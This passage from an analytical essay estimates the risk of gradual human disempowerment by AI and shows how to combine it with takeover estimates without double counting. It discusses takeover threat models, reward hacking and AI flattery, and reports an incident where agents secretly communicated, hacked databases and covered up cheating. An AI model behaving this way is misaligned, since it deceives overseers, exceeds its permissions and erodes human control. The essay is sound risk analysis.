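Uuk and colleagues' definition of loss of control also leaves out gradual disempowerment. They begin with a fairly broad definition, in which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. They then distinguish active loss of control, where AI systems resist or get around human oversight, from passive loss, where people delegate important decisions because of competition or trust until the decisions become too complex to oversee. They exclude passive loss, which is close to the second step of the chain, and assess only systems that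 seek power without anyone intending it. Hammer Co.'s bots would therefore pass every test in the review even though the town would lose its influence over decisions.

They do rate the evidence for reward hacking, in which a system games the measure it is trained on, as weakly plausible on the basis of two studies. Systems that flatter people because training rewarded flattery have a related fault, so a forecaster who counts the neighbouring Flattery case could use this finding as weak support for it.

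### Whether people hand over decisions

People have adopted AI assistants quickly. *Who's in Charge?* cites a figure of more than 800 million weekly users in 2025 for ChatGPT alone, and British members of parliament appear to use such assistants to help write speeches. About 40% of the conversations with Anthropic's Claude that the study sampled in December 2025 were about software development. This is good evidence that people will use AI for a lot of their work. But people can delegate a task to AI and still make the decisions themselves, as a programmer does when she asks for code and then checks it.

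Kulveit and colleagues suggest measures that would come closer, such as the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems, how much money those systems spend unsupervised, and AI's share of GDP as a category separate from labour and capital. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, from the think tank RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) write that no widely accepted measures of the loss of human agency exist, and they propose three.

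Moon and Boudreaux's model comes from social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle the outcome when they agree, and minimal if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive. They would track how decisive coalitions are distributed, how big the minimal ones are, and how many people and AI systems they contain.

For example, on a nine-person town planning committee that decides by majority, any five members can settle a decision, and there are 126 possible groups of five. The model includes three ways AI could reduce people's influence over such a committee.

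- **Disenfranchisement:** Automation removes people from the decision. If the town cuts the committee to three members because software does most of the work, any two can settle a decision, and only three such pairs exist.
- **AI enfranchisement:** AI systems join the group that decides. If they take four of the nine seats, there are still 126 groups of five, but only one consists entirely of people. If the four are copies that always vote the same way, they need only one person to agree with them.
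- **Agenda control:** AI decides which options people see. All nine members are human and vote freely, but on three proposals that an AI system picked from forty.

Boudreaux considers agenda control the subtlest, because people don't know about the options they never saw. It is also the hardest to measure, because a count of the committee's seats and votes would show no change. An investigator would have to find the 37 missing proposals.

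In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux suggests three simpler indicators: how often people override an AI recommendation, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision the AI system handles. He cares more about the trend than about any single reading, because each delegation may be sensible by itself. The override rate is ambiguous, though. If officials reject 2% of recommendations, they may be approving most of them without reading them, or the system may be right 98% of the time. An office could tell these apart by planting recommendations it knows to be wrong and counting how many the officials catch.

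RAND is developing "agency audits" that would apply the model to new AI systems. So far, the model provides definitions and a way to compare institutions. The 80% in the table still depends on judging how far competition will push those institutions.

### Whether people lose income or leverage

If AI were replacing workers, labour's share of income should eventually fall. Kulveit and colleagues say it has been around 60% of US GDP for over a century. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes a narrower measure for nonfarm businesses, which fell to about 54% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since the series began in 1947. This isn't clear evidence that AI is replacing workers, because much of the decline happened in the 2000s, long before firms had AI that could do office work. Economists have attributed the decline to globalisation, weaker unions and dominant firms, among other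 things.

A lower labour share doesn't necessarily make workers poorer either. If an economy grows by 20% while labour's share falls from 60% to 55%, workers' total income rises by 10%. They can still buy food, though they have lost some relative influence over what the economy produces.

A steady labour share wouldn't be very reassuring, since wages could rise for years before they collapse, as in Kulveit and colleagues' model. The share is therefore most useful for detecting the loss once it is well under way. A more informative early sign might be what happens to the people whose jobs AI takes first. The third step becomes less likely if most of them find new work at similar pay, and more likely if the new work disappears as quickly as the old.

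People could lose political leverage even if their incomes held up, which is why researchers look to states that depend on oil revenue. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying on oil exports tended to be less democratic. He found some support for three explanations: governments with oil money can tax lightly and spend freely, they can afford to repress opponents, and their citizens move more slowly into the industrial and service jobs that tend to make people demand a say in government.

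Haber and Menaldo dispute this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Oil-rich countries may have been authoritarian for other reasons, so Haber and Menaldo followed individual countries over long periods, with some data going back to 1800. They found that countries generally didn't become more authoritarian as they relied more on oil and minerals. Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the harm appears only after the 1970s, when governments in oil-producing countries took over an industry that foreign companies had largely controlled.

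If Andersen and Ross are right, the outcome depends on who collects the money. A government that taxes or owns very profitable AI companies would resemble an oil state after the 1970s. A country whose workers lost their jobs to AI owned abroad would lose its tax base, with no new income to replace it. Its government might then need its citizens more than before, or become too weak to help them.

The oil analogy could understate or overstate the risk. Even the richest oil states have needed human soldiers, clerks and engineers, so AI could reduce governments' dependence on people much further than oil did. But many democracies would start with courts, parties and a free press that most oil states lacked when oil money arrived. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and remained one. Kulveit and colleagues also point to South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments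 invested in education and democracy followed about two generations later. This fits the idea that governments share power with people they need, but also several other explanations.

Most of these studies measure how democratic a country is, not how well it serves its people. A forecaster who counts only absolute disempowerment as a catastrophe can learn little from them.

### Whether people would notice and want to change course

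To correct course, people need to understand what is happening and know what they want. *Who's in Charge?* is the largest study of whether AI assistants weaken these abilities. Researchers at Anthropic, the ACS Research Group and the University of Toronto, two of whom also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025.

They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a project that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might convince her that the forest is scrubland, pressure her into putting economic needs ahead of the trees, or draft a public comment for her that doesn't reflect her views.

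The researchers could rarely observe a user's real values, so they mostly measured *potential* for disempowerment, which they rated as none, mild, moderate or severe. The potential to distort someone's beliefs was severe, for instance, if the assistant confirmed a delusion or invented information. They counted disempowerment as actual only when the conversation contained signs of it, such as a user who acted on a false belief or regretted sending a message the assistant had written.

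| Finding | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
| Severe potential to distort value judgements, or to distort actions | Each between 0.01% and 0.1% |
| Signs of actually distorted beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs of actually distorted actions | 0.018% |
| Signs of actually distorted value judgements | None found |

These rates are small, but if an assistant had 100 million conversations a day, the first would mean about 76,000 severe cases daily. Moderate or severe potential was much more common in conversations about personal matters. It appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those on society and culture, compared with less than 1% of those on software development.

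Two Claude models screened and rated the conversations. In validation tests, over 95% of the ratings fell within one level of a human's, so a model could still confuse moderate cases with severe ones. The measured rates of actual disempowerment are probably too low, because people who regret following advice may never return to say so.

A forecaster can't use any of these rates in the chain, because the study measures a different kind of disempowerment. Under its definition, someone who has accurate beliefs and acts on her own values isn't situationally disempowered, even if she lives in a country where nobody's vote changes anything. The definition also excludes losing a skill unless she needs it to see the world accurately or to act on her values, so the people in the Hammer Co. town who forget how to make hammers may not count as disempowered.

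The study is more useful as evidence about what users like. Among conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a thumbs-up more often than average. If companies train AI on what pleases people at the time, the market may not correct this problem. Such conversations also appeared to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers don't know why, and the mix of people leaving ratings may have changed.

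### Testing the case for resistance

Jedlička would expect correction to be more likely than any of this suggests. He objects not only that gradual scenarios leave out resistance, but more broadly that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people steadily lose power. One example he gives is a model by Ishizaki and Sugiyama, which he reports assumes no outside disruption except limited resources. He considers this unrealistic. He uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which people's anticipation of advanced AI redirects its development.

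Kulveit and colleagues write about AI that keeps advancing, but their central claims are conditional, starting with what happens if societal systems come to rely less on people. The criticism that they assume uninterrupted progress therefore doesn't fit them well, since it makes little difference to their claims whether AI reaches that point smoothly or after two crashes and a ten-year ban. Long interruptions do matter for a forecast with a deadline. A 25% chance of a worldwide halt lasting past 2100 would lower the first step in the table from 80% to 60% and the total from 7.7% to 5.8%.

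Jedlička argues more convincingly against the assumption that people would stay passive. He points to the Luddites, who broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots of the 1830s, when farm workers attacked threshing machines. More recently, Hollywood writers struck over the use of AI. He adds that many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled and may be better at organising than earlier ones. This makes it very unlikely that society would go through the transition without resistance.

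The fight might not succeed. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct impact of the Luddites and the Swing rioters was often short-lived, and the looms and threshing machines stayed. Those rioters lost even though the economy still needed most people's work. Kulveit and colleagues think that a state with advanced AI might predict protests and shut them down before they put real pressure on it. Neither source gives a probability, and history can't show whether resistance would succeed because no government has had such tools.

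His argument about differences between countries may be more important. The European Union, China and the United States already regulate AI very differently, so he doubts that disempowerment would be the same everywhere, which the phrase "global and permanent" implies. If correction has a 70% chance of failing in each of three regions and the outcomes are independent, all three fail only 34% of the time. If competition forces the other two to follow whichever region automates fastest, the figure stays near 70%. This coordination dispute could therefore double or halve the estimate for the fourth step.

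Jedlička accepts that resistance could fail. He says that suppressing a revolt could strengthen the existing order for decades or set a society's path permanently, and that events might follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest broke out. Open conflict could also end with a few people in control, or with a war that does more damage than the automation. His critique is a good reason to lower the probability of gradual disempowerment without open conflict, but a forecaster who does so should check whether some of that probability belongs to another bad outcome.

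### Whether the loss would last

The fifth step has the least evidence. People have often lost power for decades, but past regimes eventually fell or changed, which might suggest a low probability. Kulveit and colleagues argue, however, that those regimes failed partly because they still needed people. If so, history is a weaker guide to a future in which regimes no longer do.

Chin compares gradual loss of control to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when trading algorithms helped to erase almost $1 trillion from US stock markets in minutes. Chin draws the comparison because automated trading had spread for years before it caused a sudden failure. But prices rebounded within half an hour, so the crash is poor evidence that such failures last.

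RAND gives three reasons why people might not recover control: AI systems would hold the power and would have to choose to return it, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from thousands of institutions could be too expensive and complicated. The first reason applies only if AI systems could refuse. The other two are more relevant to the Rivalry case because they apply even if every system is obedient.

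The loss of skills has some theoretical support. Acemoglu et al. (2026) model an economy in which people's efforts to learn also add to a stock of general knowledge that everyone uses. Accurate personal advice from AI improves people's decisions today but gives them less reason to learn. If they cut back their efforts enough and the advice is accurate enough, the economy can reach "knowledge collapse", where general knowledge eventually vanishes even though the advice remains good. Beyond some point, more accurate AI can therefore leave people worse off. Better ways of sharing what people learn make the collapse less likely.

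This is a mathematical result that no data support yet, and it depends on how sharply people cut back. The collapse is a steady state, meaning nothing in the model pushes the economy out of it. A real society could still decide to pay people to learn, much as governments already fund research with no immediate use.

Moon and Boudreaux also describe a formal end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. If that coalition consists of AI systems, people have no formal way to regain control. But a dictator, or a committee of nine people that acts only unanimously, would fit the description too. Interpreting the number of coalitions therefore requires knowing who is in them. The mathematics can't show whether the members of that last coalition would ever choose to share power.

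Jedlička describes how early choices can become very hard to reverse, as when an act of parliament in 1846 settled which railway gauge Britain would use. This kind of lock-in could make a loss of influence permanent. But his own example of the United States, which had more than twenty incompatible gauges before its Civil War and then largely adopted one, is partly evidence against this, because it shows that a strong enough political shock can undo an arrangement that seemed fixed. The comparison with AI is limited, since AI systems might influence the governments that would have to reverse the change, and railways had no such influence.

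There is so little evidence about the fifth step that any probability from 20% to 80% seems reasonable, and a forecaster would do better to publish that range than its midpoint. To narrow it, organisations could assess whether they would be able to restore human decision-making if they had to, as Moon and Boudreaux suggest. A hospital or a ministry could try this now, while most of the people who remember how to do the work are still employed. If many organisations found that they couldn't restore it, the lower end of the range would be hard to defend.

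## How to add it to a total without counting it twice

Suppose a forecaster settles on 8% for gradual disempowerment and wants to add it to an existing estimate of AI risk. The two numbers can be added only if the existing estimate excludes every future counted in the 8%, and if the 8% is a share of all futures, not just those where nothing worse happened first. Paul Christiano's estimate shows how hard this can be to check, even when someone divides the total into parts.

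### Christiano's 46%

The guesses Christiano published in 2023 about several bad outcomes are old, but they are still a good example of a divided estimate. He gave a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete.

| Part of the 46% | Probability | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% for systems that people build, and 7% for smarter systems that AI builds later |
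| Most people die without a takeover | 9% | More destructive war or terrorism, as a direct result of AI or in the rapid change that follows |
| Humanity ruins its future in some other way | 15% | People driving themselves crazy, a permanent dystopia, unwise commitments |

Christiano also gave a 20% chance that most people die within those ten years. Adding this to the 46% would count it twice, because 11 of the 20 points come from deaths in a takeover and the other 9 are already in the second row of the table.

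Christiano used "takeover" to mean a world that AI systems govern after people have failed to build systems that share their values or care much about helping them. This doesn't require the systems to seize power deliberately or quickly, and many people might survive. His talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* starts from a world that people find hard to understand because so many AI systems are at work in it. The systems think fast and have seen far more data about their own fields than any person has. People once had to understand a system quite well to deploy it, but AI may take over that job too. This world resembles the later stages of gradual disempowerment, so some slow losses probably belong in the 22%.

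Others belong in the 15%, but so do many futures that aren't gradual disempowerment. A dictator who seized power in a week and kept it forever would count, as would a commitment that humanity made in a hurry and could never undo. The 9% could also include some structural erosion, if a weakened society stumbled into a war that killed most people.

Gradual disempowerment may therefore be spread across all three parts, and nobody can work out its share from the published numbers. Treating the 15% as Christiano's estimate of it would include sudden dictatorships and miss slow takeovers. Adding 8 points to the 46% would mostly count the same futures twice, because the 46% is meant to cover every irreversible loss in the first ten years and to leave out only losses that become irreversible later.

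Even this deadline is slightly imprecise. One reader noticed that the total had a time limit but the 7% for later takeovers seemed not to. Christiano answered that he expected almost all takeovers to happen within the ten years, and that his views weren't precise enough to separate the rest. He had already warned that he might say 50% one day and 33% another. Confusing the 22% with the 46% is a serious mistake, but correcting a total like his by a point or two isn't worth much effort.

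Christiano gave newer figures in September 2026, when he joined the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years. He thinks this loss of control could follow soon after AI systems automate AI research. It is closest to the takeover part of his old estimate, and he gave no new figures for the other two parts. The 15% includes the 4%, so adding them would count the first year's risk twice.

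Christiano has now published 15% estimates for three different outcomes: takeover by systems that people build, ruining the future in other ways, and losing control within three years. If he still put takeover at 22%, about two thirds of that risk would fall in the next three years, even though he thinks automating AI research could take longer. His overall figure has probably risen, but he hasn't published a new one.

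### Counting each future once

When two categories overlap, the probability that at least one of them happens is

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

The last term subtracts the overlap, which the first two terms count twice. With three categories, a forecaster subtracts the overlap of each pair, then adds back any futures that fit all three, because the subtractions removed them entirely.

In an invented example, a forecaster estimates 10% for misalignment, 6% for power concentration and 8% for gradual disempowerment, which sum to 24%. To find the overlap, the forecaster can divide the 8 points for gradual disempowerment among the earlier cases of Flattery (AI that drifts from what people want), Dividends (obedient AI with a few owners) and Rivalry (obedient AI whose leaders have lost control to competition).

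| Kind of slow loss | Share of the 8 points | Already counted under | Points to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | 3 | Misalignment | 0 |
| Dividends | 2 | Power concentration | 0 |
| Rivalry | 3 | Neither | 3 |

Five of the 8 points are already in the estimate, which leaves 3 to add. If misalignment and power concentration don't overlap each other, the total is 10 + 6 + 3 = 19%.

The answer depends on what the forecaster meant by misalignment. If the 10% covers only AI systems that seek power, as Carlsmith's estimate does, it leaves out Flattery, so the overlap shrinks to 2 points and the total rises to 22%. Someone who accepts Davidson's tenfold ratio would give Rivalry much less than 3 points, and the total would be closer to 16%. The total must be between 16%, if the other two categories already include all 8 points, and 24%, if they include none.

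Misalignment and power concentration can also overlap. A general might use AI to take over a country and govern it through systems that quietly ignore some of his orders. If 2 percentage points of risk fall in both categories, the two together cover 14% instead of 16%, and adding the 3 points for Rivalry gives 17%.

It's usually easier to avoid the overlap than to subtract it. A forecaster can put the categories in order, as Critch and Tsimerman's taxonomy does, and estimate misalignment, then power concentration without misalignment, then gradual disempowerment with neither. The order changes the size of each category but not the total, so the 3% for gradual disempowerment in this list is comparable with another forecaster's 8% only if both used the same order.

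Merging overlapping categories also avoids double counting. In the discussion of Kulveit and colleagues' paper, one participant gave about 40% to gradual disempowerment, extreme power concentration and the loss of democracy taken together, and about 10% to a direct takeover by scheming AI after precautions, so they didn't have to draw a line between Dividends and Rivalry. But a reader who worries about only one of the merged outcomes can't tell how much of the 40% it accounts for.

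### Which comes first

People often estimate the risk of gradual disempowerment by imagining that nothing worse happens first. Zvi Mowshowitz does something like this in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, where he calls it a "Phase 2" problem. In Phase 1, people lose if they fail to solve alignment or to prevent catastrophic misuse. If they succeed at both, they then face gradual disempowerment.

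Suppose there is a 20% chance of an early AI takeover, and a 10% chance of a gradual loss if no takeover occurs. The gradual loss can happen only in the remaining 80% of futures, so it adds 80% × 10% = 8 points. The total is 28%, rather than the 30% you would get by adding the two chances directly.

An error of two percentage points hardly matters next to the uncertainty in either estimate, but the error grows quickly as the risks increase. If a takeover had a 60% chance, and gradual loss had a 50% chance in futures without a takeover, adding the two would give an impossible 110%. The correct total is 60% + 40% × 50% = 80%.

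Addition is right if the forecaster means that 10% of *all* futures end in a gradual loss without an early takeover. The total is then 30%, and the chance of a gradual loss in the futures that escape takeover is 10 out of 80, or 12.5%. An estimate of "10% for gradual disempowerment" could mean 10% of all futures or 10% of those that escape takeover.

Mismatched deadlines can also leave some risk out of the total. Someone might take Christiano's 15% for the next three years and add an invented 10% chance of gradual loss by 2100 in the futures that survive. This gives 15% + 85% × 10% = 23.5%, but it assumes that no takeover can happen after the three years. If the surviving futures also have a 10% chance of a later takeover before any gradual loss, the total is 1 − 0.85 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 31%.

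The order may be hard to establish anyway. Mowshowitz points out that "gradual" is relative to the usual takeover scenario and could still mean only a few years. For example, people might lose most of their influence by 2040 and then face a takeover in 2041. A sensible rule is to count such a future under whichever loss first became irreversible. This one belongs under takeover if people could still have reversed course in 2040, and under gradual disempowerment if they couldn't, even if the takeover then made the result much worse.

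### How one risk changes the other

Gradual disempowerment and abrupt takeover may not be independent risks, even though Kulveit and colleagues introduce the first in contrast to the second. Raymond Douglas, one of their paper's main authors, has said he is interested in gradual disempowerment partly because he thinks it makes takeover more likely. He compares this to how races between developers raise that risk, though he thinks the effect is more general. He also accepts that the paper doesn't develop the connection much. One possible reason for the connection is that a system trying to seize power would have an easier time in a country whose army, tax office and power grid already ran on AI than in one where it had to get past thousands of officials.

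To see what this does to a total, suppose there is a 50% chance that society comes to depend heavily on AI. If it does and escapes a takeover, it has a 20% chance of losing its influence permanently in the slow way. One forecaster thinks takeover has a 10% chance whether or not society is dependent. Another agrees about the independent society but thinks dependence raises the chance to 30%. (All of these numbers are invented.)

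| | Dependence doesn't affect takeover | Dependence makes takeover easier |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover | 10% | 20% |
| Slow loss without takeover | 9% | 7% |
| Total | 19% | 27% |

Accepting Douglas's claim adds 10 points to takeover but subtracts 2 from the slow loss, because some of the dependent societies now suffer a takeover first. The slow loss therefore looks less important in the second column, but dependence matters more there, because preventing it altogether would remove 17 of the 27 points and leave only the 10% chance of takeover.

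A forecaster who put the chance of takeover at 20% should raise that estimate after reading Douglas if they had imagined today's society, where people still do most of the work, but not if they had already accounted for societies dependent on AI.

Gradual disempowerment could also make an AI rebellion less likely, at least for a while, because an AI system that gains influence every year by being useful has less reason to risk one.

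Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, connects the two risks differently. He thinks today's AI systems are too unreliable to take over, and that the same unreliability makes a slower loss more likely. An AI agent that succeeds at a task 80% of the time will succeed at least once in four attempts 99.8% of the time, but in all four only 41% of the time. On one test of real tax work, the best models were right 78% of the time on a single attempt, but were right five times in a row only 29% of the time.

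A takeover would probably need a long run of successes. Skorburg considers routes such as an AI system running a criminal enterprise for months or years without getting caught, or behaving well until robots can do without human supply chains. The agents that companies use today do much less on their own. Skorburg cites a study in which 68% of the deployed agents that researchers could measure took at most ten steps before a person intervened.

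But companies want reliability, and Skorburg expects them to get it largely by rebuilding human work around what AI can do. The robotaxi company Waymo started in marked-off parts of suburban Phoenix, where the roads were new and the weather was good, and used what it learned there to improve. If offices and ministries rearrange themselves to suit AI, undoing the change could be very hard. Skorburg thinks the most plausible existential risks come from handovers that people can't easily reverse, and he connects these to Kasirzadeh's accumulative risks.

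His argument is weaker if an AI system can fail without serious consequences. The 41% applies when every attempt has to work, as it might for a system hiding from the police, while the 99.8% applies when one success is enough, as when thousands of copies look for a way into a network and nobody notices the failures. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* reports that in the 2026 Hugging Face incident, AI agents communicated secretly through message boards, hacked into outside databases and covered up their cheating. The article finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, and breaking into a database falls far short of governing the world. Still, the incident shows that agents with ordinary failure rates can do some of the things a takeover would require.

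Another researcher, Stephen Casper, connects the risks through alignment in an interview with Liron Shapira titled *This Harvard Prof Says AI Alignment Will BACKFIRE*. Casper, an incoming professor of public policy at Harvard, isn't very worried that rogue AI will kill everyone. He expects something closer to gradual disempowerment, in which a handful of companies hold extremely powerful AI and the public grows weaker. He wants to halt research on aligning superintelligent systems with their creators' goals, which most people in the field regard as protection against catastrophe. If he's right, work that makes takeover less likely could make gradual disempowerment more likely.

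The table applies these beliefs to the earlier example of a 20% takeover risk and a 10% risk of gradual loss without one.

| Belief | Early takeover | Gradual loss if no takeover | Gradual loss overall | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 20% | 10% | 8% | 28% |
| Unreliability hinders takeover | 5% | 10% | 9.5% | 14.5% |
| Unreliability hinders takeover and feeds the gradual loss | 5% | 20% | 19% | 24% |
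| Alignment research hinders takeover but feeds the gradual loss | 10% | 20% | 18% | 28% |

In the second row, the gradual loss becomes slightly more likely overall because more futures survive long enough to face it, although it is no more dangerous than before. In the third row, which is closest to Skorburg's view, the total is only 4 points below the starting example, but most of the risk has moved from takeover to the gradual loss. In the last row, the alignment research has halved the risk of takeover but left the total unchanged. A forecaster who published only the total would hide that change from anyone deciding what to fund.

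Skorburg and Douglas could both be right, because Skorburg doesn't expect AI to stay unreliable. Companies might rebuild their work around unreliable systems, and more reliable ones might then replace them in a society that can no longer function without AI. If the third row also included a 15% chance of takeover at this later stage, takeover would return to about 19%, gradual loss would fall to 16%, and the total would be about 35%. Using Skorburg's argument to lower an estimate for the whole century, rather than for the next few years, would leave out this later risk of takeover.

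### What to report with the number

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) gathers several estimates that are hard to compare. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction in the next decade at over 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel-winning AI researcher, has given 10% to 20% for AI causing extinction, but the article gives no time frame. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given 25% for things going "really, really badly", which could include many outcomes besides extinction. Axios describes doom as a catch-all for several paths, but lists only misuse, systems that escape human control, and AI that improves itself too fast for people to contain. A reader can't tell from the article whether any of these estimates includes gradual disempowerment.

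Breakthrough Journal objects to p(doom) partly because precise-looking figures can hide the path to the catastrophe and the assumptions behind it. It favors examining the paths directly. A forecaster can address part of that objection by publishing five things with the number.

| Item | What to state | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Which futures count, and whether anyone has to die | Nearly everyone dies, or permanently loses influence over the institutions that govern them |
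| Deadline | The date, and what has to happen by then | The loss becomes irreversible by 2100 |
| Causes | The categories, what each one means, and how hard people try to prevent them | Misaligned AI, including AI that flatters; rule by a few; gradual loss with neither. People make the efforts they seem likely to make |
| Overlap rule | How the categories fit together | Each future counts once, under the first cause on the list that fits |
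| Range | The central estimate, its parts, and low and high values | 19% (10 + 6 + 3), with a range from 8% to 35% |

Prevention belongs in the list because it can change the estimate more than any overlap does. In 2023 Christiano said his 15% probability of takeover by AI systems that people build would be more like 50% if nobody made any effort to avoid it, though he doubted that "no effort" had a clear meaning.

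The example's range comes from adding the low values for all three parts (4 + 3 + 1) and then the high values (18 + 10 + 7). If the parts were independent, this would exaggerate the uncertainty, because the forecaster would be unlikely to be wrong in the same direction about all of them. But weak courts or a fierce race between states could make misalignment, rule by a few and gradual loss more likely together, so the forecaster has reason to keep the range wide.
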